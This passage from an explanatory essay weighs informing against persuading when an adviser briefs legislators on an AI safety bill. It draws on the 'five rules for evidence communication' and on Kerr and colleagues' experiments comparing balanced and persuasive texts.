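Some researchers think people who explain evidence shouldn't try to win support at all. *Five rules for evidence communication* (Blastland, Freeman and colleagues, 2020) recommends that communicators inform rather than persuade, give a balanced account without pretending that both sides have equal evidence, disclose uncertainty, say how good the evidence is, and correct likely misunderstandings in advance.

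The case for informing is strong when the audience has to make the decision. Legislators have to weigh the safety benefits of the rule against its costs. Critics of the bills in Congress say one cost may be that slower development makes American companies less competitive. Legislators can't weigh the two sides if their adviser has left one out. The adviser may also be wrong about the danger, and a persuasive metaphor is especially hard to correct for, since people in the crime experiments rarely realized that one had influenced them.

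People who favor persuasion can answer that no wording is neutral. A legislator who already thinks of AI as a race will probably interpret even a balanced briefing that way, so an adviser who refuses to offer another image leaves that view unchallenged. Opponents of the rule will also be trying to persuade. FrameWorks writes for advocates who have already decided what they want, and its toolkit openly aims to increase support for regulation. These advocates could say that if a catastrophe is a real possibility, an adviser who explains it fairly but unmemorably has not done enough.

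Kerr and colleagues tested the five rules together in two experiments with British adults. In the first, on COVID-19 vaccines, people trusted a balanced text about as much as a persuasive one. In the second, 1,034 people read about a new nuclear power station. Those who read the balanced text trusted the information and its source slightly more (by 0.17 and 0.20 standard deviations), and the difference was larger among people who disliked nuclear power. But the persuasive text produced more support for the power station.

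The second experiment therefore gives each side some evidence. It had no group that read nothing, so we can't tell whether the persuasive text raised support or the balanced text lowered it. The experiments also didn't test metaphors, and the persuasive texts came from official documents that weren't designed to be as persuasive as possible.

The two positions overlap more than their names suggest. An accurate metaphor can inform people by helping them understand who is involved and what each of them risks. Kerr and colleagues also point out that a message could give all the balanced information and still openly make a recommendation, though they didn't test this combination. The adviser does this briefly by recommending the rule, saying where the comparison with ice fails, and mentioning the objection about China.

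How far she should go in recommending the rule depends on whom she works for. A campaigner can recommend it if the legislators know she is campaigning. Someone in the legislature's research office should use the lake only to explain why developers might not wait on their own, then set out the arguments for and against the rule, along with the alternatives. She should also be willing to tell a legislator who likes the image that it doesn't show how thin the ice is.
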